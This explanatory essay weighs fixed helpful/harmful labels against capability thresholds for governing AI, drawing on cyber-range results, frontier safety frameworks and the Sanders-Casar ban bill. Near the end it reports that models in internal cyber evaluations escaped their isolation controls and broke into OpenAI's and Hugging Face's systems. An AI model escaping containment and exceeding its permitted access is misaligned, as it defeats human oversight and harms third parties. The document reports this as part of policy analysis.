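# Thresholds and categorical labels for classifying AI capabilities by risk

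## Capabilities, risk and what a classification decides

A capability is something an AI system can do, such as translate a contract, plan an experiment or find flaws in software. Systems have a given capability to different degrees, and many capabilities can be used for both good and bad ends. Governments, companies and researchers who want to limit the dangerous capabilities and encourage the useful ones therefore need a way to classify them. They can choose between two main designs. One gives each capability a fixed label, helpful or harmful, whatever level a system has reached. The other sets levels within a capability and requires protective measures once a system reaches them. Three of the leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use the second design in their published safety frameworks.

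### One capability at several levels

A single capability can cover a wide range of skill levels. In finding software flaws, for example, a weak system helps a programmer tidy code by spotting an unused variable or a missing check. A strong one finds previously unknown flaws, works out how to exploit them, and chains them together to take control of a well-defended network. Both use much the same underlying skill of reading code and seeing how it could go wrong.

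The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading models' cyber skills and grades the tests by the experience a person would need to pass them. The Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes four grades: technical non-expert, such as a data analyst who knows computers but little about security; apprentice, with roughly one to three years in the field; practitioner, with three to ten years; and expert, with more than ten. The Institute found that models completed apprentice tasks 9% of the time in late 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the figure at 50%, and by then one model had completed tasks at expert level.

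To test the top of the scale, the institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into on its own. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 out of 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. It also cautions that the institute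 had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

The strong end of the scale is dangerous, but much of the benefit lies there too. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers of both programs have since fixed the flaws. Anthropic reported that by late May 2026 it and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and patching them. An attacker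 who learns of a flaw before it is patched can exploit it, so even the defensive use of a strong system carries some danger until the repairs catch up.

### From capability to risk

A capability is something a system can do, while risk is the likelihood and severity of harm. Assessing the risk from a capability requires a threat model, which describes a path from the capability to a harm, including the actor, the steps and the obstacles. For example, a criminal gang of modest skill might ask a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, get a working exploit, enter the network, lock the patient records and demand a ransom. The obstacles are the hospital's patches and monitoring, and whatever the model's developer has done to make the model refuse.

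One capability can contribute to several threat models. Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) lists two separate cyber dangers: an AI system could greatly strengthen the hacking operations of a moderately resourced state, or greatly speed up the discovery of valuable new vulnerabilities by anyone. A threat model that holds the world's defences fixed will overstate some risks, because obstacles can grow. Karnofsky gives the example of fraud. If AI makes fraud easier, early incidents may push banks to spend more on detection, perhaps with the same AI, and so reduce the potential for fraud before the damage becomes very large.

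Uplift is how much a model improves a person's performance over what that person would manage without it. In one experiment, the AI Security Institute asked people without expertise to write a plan for viral recovery, a laboratory procedure that produces live virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with a group that had only the internet. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so the success rate rises by less than 4.7 times. For example, if 10% of the internet group had succeeded (an assumed figure), their odds would be 1 to 9, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 34% for the group using models. A feasible plan is also only one step towards harm, since someone would still have to carry it out in a laboratory.

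That experiment is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how well its protections hold. The quickest evaluations the institute uses are question sets and small hacking puzzles that a computer can grade. Longer tasks ask a model to write a complete laboratory protocol or to operate in a simulated network. In red-teaming, experts try to break a model's protections. Uplift studies with human subjects come closest to measuring the risk itself, but they are slow and expensive, and nobody can run the ideal one. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) observes that, for biological weapons, the ideal experiment would have amateurs actually make and release the weapon.

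A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capability. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run automatic filters over questions and answers, restrict who may use a model, and guard its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model privately and train the refusals away. Safeguards have improved. For certain kinds of malicious request, the AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get round the protections of two models released six months apart. But it has also found a way round the protections of every system it has tested, so some risk, called residual risk, remains even with safeguards in place.

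A hypothetical example shows how these quantities are related. Suppose 200 people a year try to break into hospital networks and 2% succeed unaided, which makes 4 break-ins. With free use of a strong model, 10% would succeed, which makes 20. The uplift is therefore eight percentage points, or 16 extra break-ins a year. Now suppose safeguards keep 90% of these people from getting any useful help. Of the 20 who still get it, 2 succeed, and of the other 180, 3.6 succeed without it. The total is 5.6 break-ins, so the residual risk from the model is 1.6 extra break-ins a year. This calculation doesn't account for how severe each break-in is, or for the possibility that hospitals use the same model to fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them.

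### Protective technologies first

The hope that defenses will be ready before dangerous technologies arrive is older than AI safety frameworks. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because there are too many independent powers and too little surveillance to fully enforce a ban. People can, however, affect how fast technologies develop and, to some extent, the order in which they arrive. Bostrom advised slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others, such as by developing vaccines and protective gear before biological weapons. This strategy is called differential technological development.

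The record of bans gives the argument some support. Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* surveys attempts to control technologies and finds that bans can work when the infrastructure is large and visible, when few people want the technology, or when a single authority decides. They tend to fail when a technology is cheap, easy to spread and in high demand. US controls on the export of encryption in the 1990s failed largely because code is so easy to copy and share. AI that finds software flaws has some features that favor a ban and some that work against it. Training a leading model takes enormous resources, but the AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that models with freely downloadable weights trailed the best closed ones in cyber skill by only four to seven months. The institute describes that gap as time for defenders to prepare, and Project Glasswing was an attempt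 to use it.

Sandberg distinguishes several ways one technology can make another safer. It can modify the risky technology, as electronic locks on nuclear weapons do; reduce the harm without changing the technology, as seat belts do; or replace the technology, as solar power replaces coal. A clear current example is encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which engineers are working to install before quantum computers can break ordinary encryption.

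All of this assumes that somebody can tell in advance which technologies protect and which endanger. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) argues that its approach requires the ability to anticipate a technology's impacts and to change its timing, and finds that both are sometimes possible. Soviet military censors failed to anticipate impacts in the 1960s, when they saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar and let it appear in the open literature. American engineers then used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction works better when the danger is part of what defines a technology, as with nuclear weapons, and worse for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and indirect. By that standard, the effects of finding software flaws are hard to predict. Bostrom regarded developments as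 neutral for security in most circumstances if they advance attack and defence equally, but whether flaw-finding stays neutral depends a good deal on who gets the capability first and how fast they patch.

### The two designs and the decisions that depend on them

With categorical labels, someone sorts whole capabilities in advance. Forethought, a research organisation, sketches a version that would limit capabilities with major risks, permit those of general benefit and encourage those that help society cope with AI. A capability keeps its label as systems improve, so a funder or legislator can act on the label before any system has the capability.

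The level design classifies models by how much of a capability they have, rather than judging the capability itself. A developer or regulator sets one or more capability thresholds, which are levels at which particular safeguards or decisions become compulsory, and then tests each new model against them. For example, a system that can break into well-defended networks carries many special duties, none of which apply to an assistant that tidies code.

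Funders often need a classification earliest. Forethought suggests that governments pay for protective capabilities through grants, prizes and advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to pay for access to a capability once someone has built it. The decision about what to train comes next. Forethought proposes reserving very large training runs for an international project only if they aim to automate AI research or develop other potentially catastrophic technologies, and leaving companies free to do the rest.

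Developers can choose who gets access to a model as well as whether to release it. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In October 2026 it opened its advanced cyber capabilities to qualifying security professionals, with three grades of access. Publishing a model's weights permanently ends this control, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies.

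Developers must also decide what to protect, and against whom. A company can afford security strong enough to stop an ordinary criminal. But Anthropic (2026) cites a judgement by the research institute RAND that model weights cannot currently be protected against top-priority operations by the most capable hacking organisations. Nobody would want to spend heavily on protecting a model that only tidies code, so a classification that does not distinguish it from a model that can break into computer systems will lead developers to waste money or leave a dangerous model unguarded.

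### If-then commitments

The level design usually takes the form of an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if they are not ready. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment paper. Suppose a model can advise a malicious amateur well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet those conditions should not release the model or even keep it. In practice this probably means pausing development when warning signs appear, since it is hard to meet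 the conditions for keeping a model that has already crossed the threshold.

Such a commitment appeals partly because people can agree on it while disagreeing about when, or whether, the capability will arrive. Even someone who thinks it never will has agreed to little more than some testing. The commitment also gives evaluation designers a definite question to answer and lets a company plan backwards from the date when it expects to need the safeguards. Karnofsky would reserve such commitments for safeguards that are costly or take long preparation, because a developer can adopt the others as soon as the risk looks plausible. The obvious weakness is that somebody has to be able to tell when the condition has been met. After two and a half years with such a policy, Anthropic conceded that pre-set capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it had expected.

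METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces how the idea spread. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in 2023, and Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months with broadly similar frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so, nine of them with capability thresholds. Legislators then took up the practice. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, follow and publish a framework that covers, among other things, the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish a framework for managing such risks. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act sets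 more requirements for the thresholds. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Both the Californian law and the European code let developers decide where to set the thresholds.

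## Sorting capabilities into helpful and harmful categories

A legislator, funder or researcher assigns fixed labels by listing what AI systems can do or may soon do, sorting these capabilities into groups, and setting a rule for each group. These steps require nearly all the judgement. Afterwards, an official only has to establish which group a system belongs to.

### Forethought's proposal

Forethought published its version as a short note, which its author describes as work in progress and does not plan to develop further. The note responds to plans for an international AI project, including earlier ones by the same author. Such plans usually put all training above a certain amount of computing under the project's control, so they would stop companies from building the most helpful systems as well as the most dangerous ones. The author instead proposes sorting capabilities into those to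 limit, those to permit and those to encourage.

One capability to limit is explaining how to make a biological weapon. Another is superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field) that acts on its own with wide powers. Cancer screening is one capability to permit.

The note lists five kinds of AI to encourage. Forecasting would show decision-makers what is coming, including the next AI capabilities. Policy analysis would set out possible responses and their likely effects. AI could help with ethical deliberation on new questions, such as the treatment of digital minds, and could gather the views of far more citizens than governments can consult now. It could broker agreements between companies or governments that benefit every side, and it could tutor officials and the public fast enough to keep them up to date. The author calls this group "artificial wisdom" and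 hopes to see narrow systems that are superhuman in these fields, as today's chess programs are at chess, before anyone has more general or more dangerous systems.

The author worries most about AI that can automate AI research, including chip design. Once AI can do all of this work, the author expects progress to become super-exponential, with each doubling of capability taking less time than the one before. AI would then advance quickly from systems that people can easily control to superintelligence that they may not be able to control. A small lead over rivals could also become decisive and concentrate power in very few hands.

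Some simple arithmetic shows why this would favour a label over a set of levels. Suppose a system's skill doubles every six months, so that four doublings take two years. Now suppose instead that each doubling makes the system a better researcher and halves the time to the next one. The four doublings then take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, a little over 11 months in total, and the total would never reach 12 however many more followed. In the first case, a developer that needs six months to prepare safeguards could start one doubling ahead. In the second, starting one doubling ahead of the fourth would leave only about three weeks. If growth is anything like the second case, fine distinctions between levels of research skill would be of little use, because a system would pass through the levels before anyone had finished testing it. It would be safer to restrict the whole activity early.

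This sum leaves out limits that real research would face, such as the supply of chips and the time experiments take. But there is some evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Reason, an American libertarian magazine, reported the estimate in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article hostile to the bill in its title.

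### How the rule would work

Forethought's rule combines capability labels with a threshold. The international project's monopoly would cover only training that uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations and also aims at one of the limited capabilities. The threshold is based on the amount of computation used in training and does not directly measure what the resulting system can do. It would exempt universities and small firms, leaving only a handful of companies to supervise.

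The author considers two ways to put this into law. The first would require companies to get permission for every training run above the computing limit. Authorities would grant it to companies that they trusted, that accepted oversight, and that promised not to try to meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. The second would require no permission but would make it illegal to create a system above the limit that does meaningfully improve that automation. The author regards the permit system as more restrictive and the prohibition as riskier. The permit system applies the label largely to what a company is trying to do, whereas the prohibition applies it to what the finished system can do. A company could therefore break the prohibition by accident if a model it had trained for ordinary programming turned out to be good at research.

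Enforcement would be intense. The project could regularly audit a model's capabilities during training, or place its own supervisors inside the company. The author thinks companies would have little reason to cheat because they would probably be caught, could lose the right to train models or have their staff jailed, and could still make large profits from AI that does not do AI research.

The author deals with the lack of an exact definition in the same way. Financial fraud is illegal even though no law can spell out every condition under which it occurs, and the same could be true of building AI that automates research. The comparison works well for supervision, since a few large firms in constant contact with a regulator can ask about doubtful cases before they act. It works less well for the problems a vague boundary causes. Most honest business is nothing like fraud, so the vagueness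 seldom affects it, but much of the most useful AI work closely resembles AI research. The same skill that speeds up a hospital's software can speed up the training of the next model. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reports that leading labs made two disclosures in one week of September 2026, both showing that AI increasingly builds the next version of itself. A rule against that would restrict work central to these companies' business.

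One reader of the note objected that it would be difficult to draw a bright line around AI that can meaningfully do AI research by itself, and asked whether anyone had outlined a definition. The difficulty is mostly in deciding what counts as "meaningfully". A model's contribution to AI research could be as minor as correcting a typo in training code, or it could extend to choosing, running and interpreting the experiments, which would automate a good part of the work. The label has to begin somewhere between the two, and Anthropic has also found that point hard to define. As in the fraud comparison, a law can work without an exact boundary, but a company planning a training run would still have to guess where a court or regulator would draw the line.

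### What the author hopes to gain, and at what risk

The author sees several advantages in this approach over a ban on all advanced development outside the project. Better forecasting and advice would help human decision-makers keep up for longer once AI progress accelerates. Companies would object less, because they could still do cutting-edge research and profit from it, and might even buy a share in the project. Countries outside the project would have less reason to race, since they would already get many of the benefits. Some capabilities are also good for a rival to have. For example, two hostile governments lose nothing if both can use AI to find treaties that benefit each of them.

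This approach depends on being able to build the helpful capabilities without the harmful ones, which is far from certain. A chess program can be superhuman and narrow because chess has fixed rules and requires no outside knowledge. Forecasting a war or advising on a treaty requires broad knowledge and general reasoning, and a system with enough of both may also be good at research.

The author acknowledges two risks. The list of limited capabilities may miss something dangerous, because nobody can label a danger they have not thought of, and third parties may turn a model with only permitted capabilities into one with prohibited capabilities. The author concedes that these problems may prove too hard to get around, but thinks it could be worth accepting slightly more risk from dangerous capabilities in return for much more benefit from the helpful ones, including help in preventing other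 catastrophes.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently prohibit AI systems that fall under the label "superintelligence". According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill has two definitions of the label, one covering systems that outperform people in most cognitive domains or tasks and the other covering systems that could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power.

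The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, meaning features that "could lead to" superintelligence. The ban would apply even to systems used only inside a company. The traits include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and to bypass restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Penalties run up to 20 years in prison, and Reason points out that they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

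Like Forethought's scheme, the bill includes a computing threshold. It would pause work on all systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Forethought's restriction applies only when a training run meets both the computing limit and the label, whereas the bill's pause and its ban on traits are separate provisions, and a system can fall under either.

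The main criticism is that the traits describe AI that people already use. Reason quotes the sponsors' press release, which says that today's models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Lawyers could argue over whether doubling the pace of improvement counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers systems that "automate" research, with no such qualifier. The other traits raise the same difficulty. Any competent chatbot can write a convincing lie for a novelist, but the label doesn't specify what level of ability counts as the capacity to deceive humans.

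Banning a model for having any one trait makes wrongful bans more likely. Suppose an assessor checks harmless models for six traits and has an independent 10% chance of wrongly finding each one. The chance that a harmless model passes all six checks is 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 53%, so the rule would ban nearly half of all harmless models. Requiring stronger evidence for each trait would reduce this share, but it would also allow more of the dangerous ones.

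Roll Call reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and praised medical breakthroughs, so the sponsors evidently mean to leave much of AI alone. The bill's text does not do that if the traits cover most general-purpose models, though sponsors who want to halt advanced development anyway may not mind including current models.

The bill divided even people who worry about advanced AI. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that employees of several leading companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, and certainly needs an AI agency, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but asked for a more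 measured approach. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, rejected the idea because more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. The bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress. In November, Casar said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, would be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans. That bill would reduce the list to roughly the capability that Forethought put first.

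### Red lines

Campaigners often call such prohibitions red lines, meaning limits that nobody may cross, whatever the expected benefit. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September 2026 there were bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain.

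A red line can forbid either a use or a capability, and compliance is checked differently for each. If the rule forbids a use, such as letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons, inspectors can check who gives the orders, regardless of what the system can do. If it forbids a capability, such as a system's ability to copy itself to other computers without permission, somebody has to test the system. Labels work best for uses, and most of the difficulties with the Sanders-Casar traits arise because those traits describe capabilities.

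Some proposals combine a red line with testing. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published by the campaign group the Future of Life Institute on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys systems that could enable cyberattacks or help build weapons, and would ban the most dangerous systems. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) regard three bills as the serious contenders in Congress, and these rely more heavily on tests. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, and would let the government block models it finds dangerous.

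### What labels do well

Labels are easy to explain. Casar could state a demand as "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and a voter or a foreign diplomat can grasp it without knowing what an evaluation is. A threshold for the same capability needs at least a description of the work, a level of performance and a way of testing it. The slogan leaves out most of what a regulator would need, but a political movement or a treaty negotiation usually has to start with something people can remember.

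Governments can also use these categories before there is a finished system to test. A government that wants better forecasting tools can start funding them this year, and one that wants no self-improving AI can refuse to fund projects that aim at it. Thresholds help much less at this stage because a research proposal has no test score.

Labels also make it possible to classify clear cases without months of expert testing. For example, a program for reading mammograms clearly belongs with the permitted capabilities, and a project to build a fully automatic AI researcher clearly does not. Because the best tests of dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive, sorting the clear cases by type would leave testers free to work on the doubtful ones.

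Finally, labels are harder for a developer to dispute. When a model scores close to a threshold, the developer can contest the test questions, the conditions or the margin of error, and under the present frameworks it usually chose the threshold too. Casar complained that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". A fixed ban leaves less to dispute once it is law, but until then people can still bargain over the definition. When Sanders and Casar announced the ban in early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. By the time the sponsors introduced the bill three weeks later, the bar had risen, and a system had to exceed human performance, by Stan's account in most domains or tasks.

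### How labels fail

The most obvious failure happens when a capability improves beyond what the labeller expected. In 2023, someone could reasonably have labelled finding software flaws as helpful, since models then failed at most apprentice-level tasks. Three years later, models could break into simulated company networks on their own. This kind of failure becomes visible when test results contradict the label, or when a permitted system starts causing the kind of damage that the prohibitions were meant to prevent. A label can also be too restrictive. A ban on anything that finds exploitable flaws would have stopped Anthropic and its partners from finding thousands of them for defenders to repair.

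A legislature or agency can relabel a capability when the facts change, which works if it acts faster than the capability grows. A better approach is to choose capabilities that stay helpful however good they become. Forethought takes this view of the group it favours, since it wants superhuman systems there. The claim is plausible for tutoring, but less so for strategic forecasting, which would also help someone planning an invasion, or for brokering agreements, which could help companies fix prices. Permitting forecasting only up to a certain standard would turn the label into a threshold.

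Forethought itself foresees failure through adaptation. In fine-tuning, someone continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples chosen to teach a particular skill. An auditor might pass a model for general laboratory work, and a third party might fine-tune it on virus research a month later. A gap between the model's test results at release and those of its modified copies would be evidence of this failure. Adaptation also gets around computing thresholds. If fine-tuning takes 10<sup>22</sup> operations, it uses a thousandth of the 10<sup>25</sup> at which the Sanders-Casar pause begins, so a rule that counted only the new training run would not cover it.

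In their September summary, the sponsors address this by counting a system as superintelligent if it "can easily be modified to exhibit" the prohibited capabilities. Auditors could apply the same idea by fine-tuning a model before they pass it, but they would still have to decide what "easily" means. If a model cost $100 million to train and another $50,000 of work, or 0.05% of that amount, would give it a prohibited skill, most people would call the change easy. At $20 million the answer is less clear. Developers can also make adaptation harder by keeping the weights private, though this gives up some of the wide access that was a reason to permit the model.

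General skills make capabilities hard to sort even when nobody modifies anything. Suppose a medical team asks a model to improve the program that reads its scans. The purpose is cancer screening, which Forethought would permit, but the work is machine learning research, which it would limit. Programming, statistics and careful reading contribute to nearly every capability on either list. This failure is evident when two competent and honest assessors put the same model in different groups, and further testing does not resolve their disagreement because they already agree about what the model can do.

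The usual reply is to apply the strictest label that fits, as the Sanders-Casar bill does. This gives a definite answer, but general-purpose models will often get the strictest label, and the permitted group may end up containing only specialised tools. Some supporters of a ban would welcome that. To keep the benefits of general models, a labeller can label uses instead, allowing the medical team's project but forbidding the use of the same model to develop its successor. Supervisors would then have to watch what people do with the model, a much larger task than classifying it once.

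Developers also have a reason to choose names that avoid the harmful label. A company that is barred from building an automated AI researcher can build a programming assistant, a tool for managing experiments and a writing aid for technical reports, and then connect them. The sign of this is that the product descriptions change but what the systems do does not. Names can also change for other reasons. Roll Call reports that in the week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would call AI in general "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake.

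The labeller can reply that the law should define a capability by what a system does, regardless of what its maker calls it, and that auditors should test connected products together. As Forethought suggests, supervisors inside the company could also see what its staff use the tools for. These measures would defeat most renaming. But auditors who measure how much of the research a system does by itself will get figures such as 20% or 60%, so the law will have to set the share at which the prohibition begins.

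## Choosing between a fixed label and a level

The choice between a fixed label and a level depends on whether a capability's balance of good and harm can change as systems improve. A fixed label is enough if every system with the capability does more good than harm, or if every one does more harm than good. A ban on automating AI research that begins once AI does a set share of the work already uses a level, because that share is a threshold.

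### The sign test

The net harm of a capability at a given level is the harm it adds to the world at that level minus the harm it prevents and any other benefits it brings, all measured in the same unit. If net harm is negative at every level a system could reach before the next review of the classification, "helpful" is a safe label. If it is positive at every such level, "harmful" is safe. If it is negative at some of these levels and positive at others, either label will be wrong for some systems, and whoever classifies the capability needs a threshold.

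A fixed label suits a capability that stays mainly helpful or mainly harmful at every level. Reading mammograms can be labelled helpful, because a better program finds more tumours and offers an attacker almost nothing. Explaining how to make a biological weapon can be labelled harmful, because honest users gain little from it at any level. A fixed label doesn't suit finding software flaws, because the balance of benefit and harm can change between a system that tidies code and one that breaks into networks.

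D(c) has to be an expected value, with each possible harm weighted by its probability. A 1% chance of losing 5,000 counts as 50, which outweighs a certain benefit of 40. Nobody has reliable curves for D or H, but the test requires only the sign of the difference between harm and benefit, and rough estimates are often enough to determine that. They aren't enough when harm and benefit are nearly equal, and a cautious classifier should treat such a case as a possible change of sign.

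The choice between a fixed label and a level depends as much on the time between reviews as on the capability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) promises a review at least once a year. Within 2026, the best models went from finishing one of the AI Security Institute's weakly defended cyber ranges to solving its hardest one. A label for flaw-finding that was reviewed yearly would have had to be right for all of these models. With monthly reviews, it would have to cover a much smaller spread of ability, and a label might be enough.

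### An example with three models

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer builds three models, each better than the last at finding software flaws. The benefit is mostly the damage defenders prevent by fixing flaws in time, and the harm is the damage from extra break-ins.

| Model | Benefit | Harm | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| Model B | 25 | 20 | +5 |
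| Model C, no safeguards | 40 | 70 | −30 |
| Model C, with safeguards | 30 | 14 | +16 |

If the government labels the skill helpful, the developer releases all three models without safeguards, and the total is 8 + 5 − 30 = −17. Banning the skill gives 0. Allowing Models A and B but not C gives 13. Requiring safeguards for C gives the highest total, 8 + 5 + 16 = 29, even though the safeguards reduce C's benefit by a quarter.

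The zero for the ban is correct only if the ban holds everywhere. If a developer abroad releases something like Model C, attackers still get it and local defenders have nothing comparable.

The 29 assumes that the developer recognises Model C when it arrives. Suppose its tests miss the model's true level with probability p, perhaps because the testers did not bring out the best it could do. A missed Model C goes out without safeguards and contributes −30 instead of 16. The expected total is then

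13 + 16(1 − p) − 30p = 29 − 46p.

With a miss rate of 20% the total is still 19.8. It reaches zero at p = 29/46, or about 0.63, and above that an outright ban does better. A threshold can lose to a milder rule much sooner. If the developer could stop after Model B without relying on capability tests, for instance under a cap on computing, it would keep 13 for certain, and the threshold does worse than that once p exceeds 16/46, or about 0.35. (A computing cap is a crude guide to capability, so in practice this 13 would not be certain either.)

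The safeguards also have to work. If Model C still does harm s with its safeguards on, and the tests never miss, the total is 43 − s. Releasing C is worthwhile only if s is below 30, so the safeguards must remove at least 57% of the original harm of 70. Moderate failures in both the tests and the safeguards add up. With a miss rate of 20% and safeguards that leave a harm of 30, the total is 7, about half the total from stopping at Model B.

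So the case for thresholds depends on reliable tests and effective safeguards. Someone who believes that tests miss most dangerous models, or that attackers get past most safeguards, can accept this arithmetic and still prefer a ban.

OpenAI faced this choice in 2026. On 7 August it concluded that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability, the higher of its two thresholds. It kept the model and added safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had to monitor every use of Astra with tools, and it estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Path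 to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September, and OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has published figures for the model's benefits and harms, so whether the safeguards were good enough to justify the release is still a matter of judgement.

The example also leaves out harm from testing itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cyber evaluations in which models ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer that waits for test results before adding protections may therefore be too late. The same document argues for accepting some of this risk because defenders currently have a brief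 "defender's window" in which AI could help them find and fix weaknesses before strong offensive tools become widely available.

### When harm outweighs benefit, and when harm is severe

The sign test finds the level at which a capability's harm begins to exceed its benefit. Companies instead set their thresholds at the level where harm would become severe without safeguards. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither company subtracts benefits when it defines these levels.

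The two points can be far apart, and either can come first. If "severe" means a harm of 15 or more in the invented example, Model B is over the company's threshold, although it does more good than harm. If "severe" means 100 or more, even Model C is under the threshold, although releasing it without safeguards does a net harm of 30.

A threshold set where harm overtakes benefit would usually trigger safeguards too late. The safeguards in the example remove a quarter of Model C's benefit and four-fifths of its harm. Model B is already net helpful, but if the safeguards worked equally well on it, they would reduce its benefit to 18.75 and its harm to 4, raising its net contribution from 5 to 14.75. For Model A, the same safeguards would remove slightly more benefit than harm. A developer that set its threshold at a harm of 15 would get the gain on Model B, which it would miss if it waited until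 harm exceeded benefit.

The companies consider benefits later, when they choose safeguards. For models that reach its cyber threshold, Google DeepMind recommends security that can protect against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It considers stricter security probably unwarranted, because automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage from a stolen model, and stricter measures would slow innovation.

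A threshold set at severe harm doesn't cover capabilities that cause considerable but less severe harm, such as helping petty fraudsters. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover harms below its threshold. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant" but not severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the addition but notes that for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the new levels differ from those for severe harm only in the words "significant" and "severe", which the company doesn't explain. The threshold for severe harm also varies widely between documents. To comply with Californian and European rules, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, a far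 lower threshold than the one in the company's voluntary framework.

### Categories first, then levels

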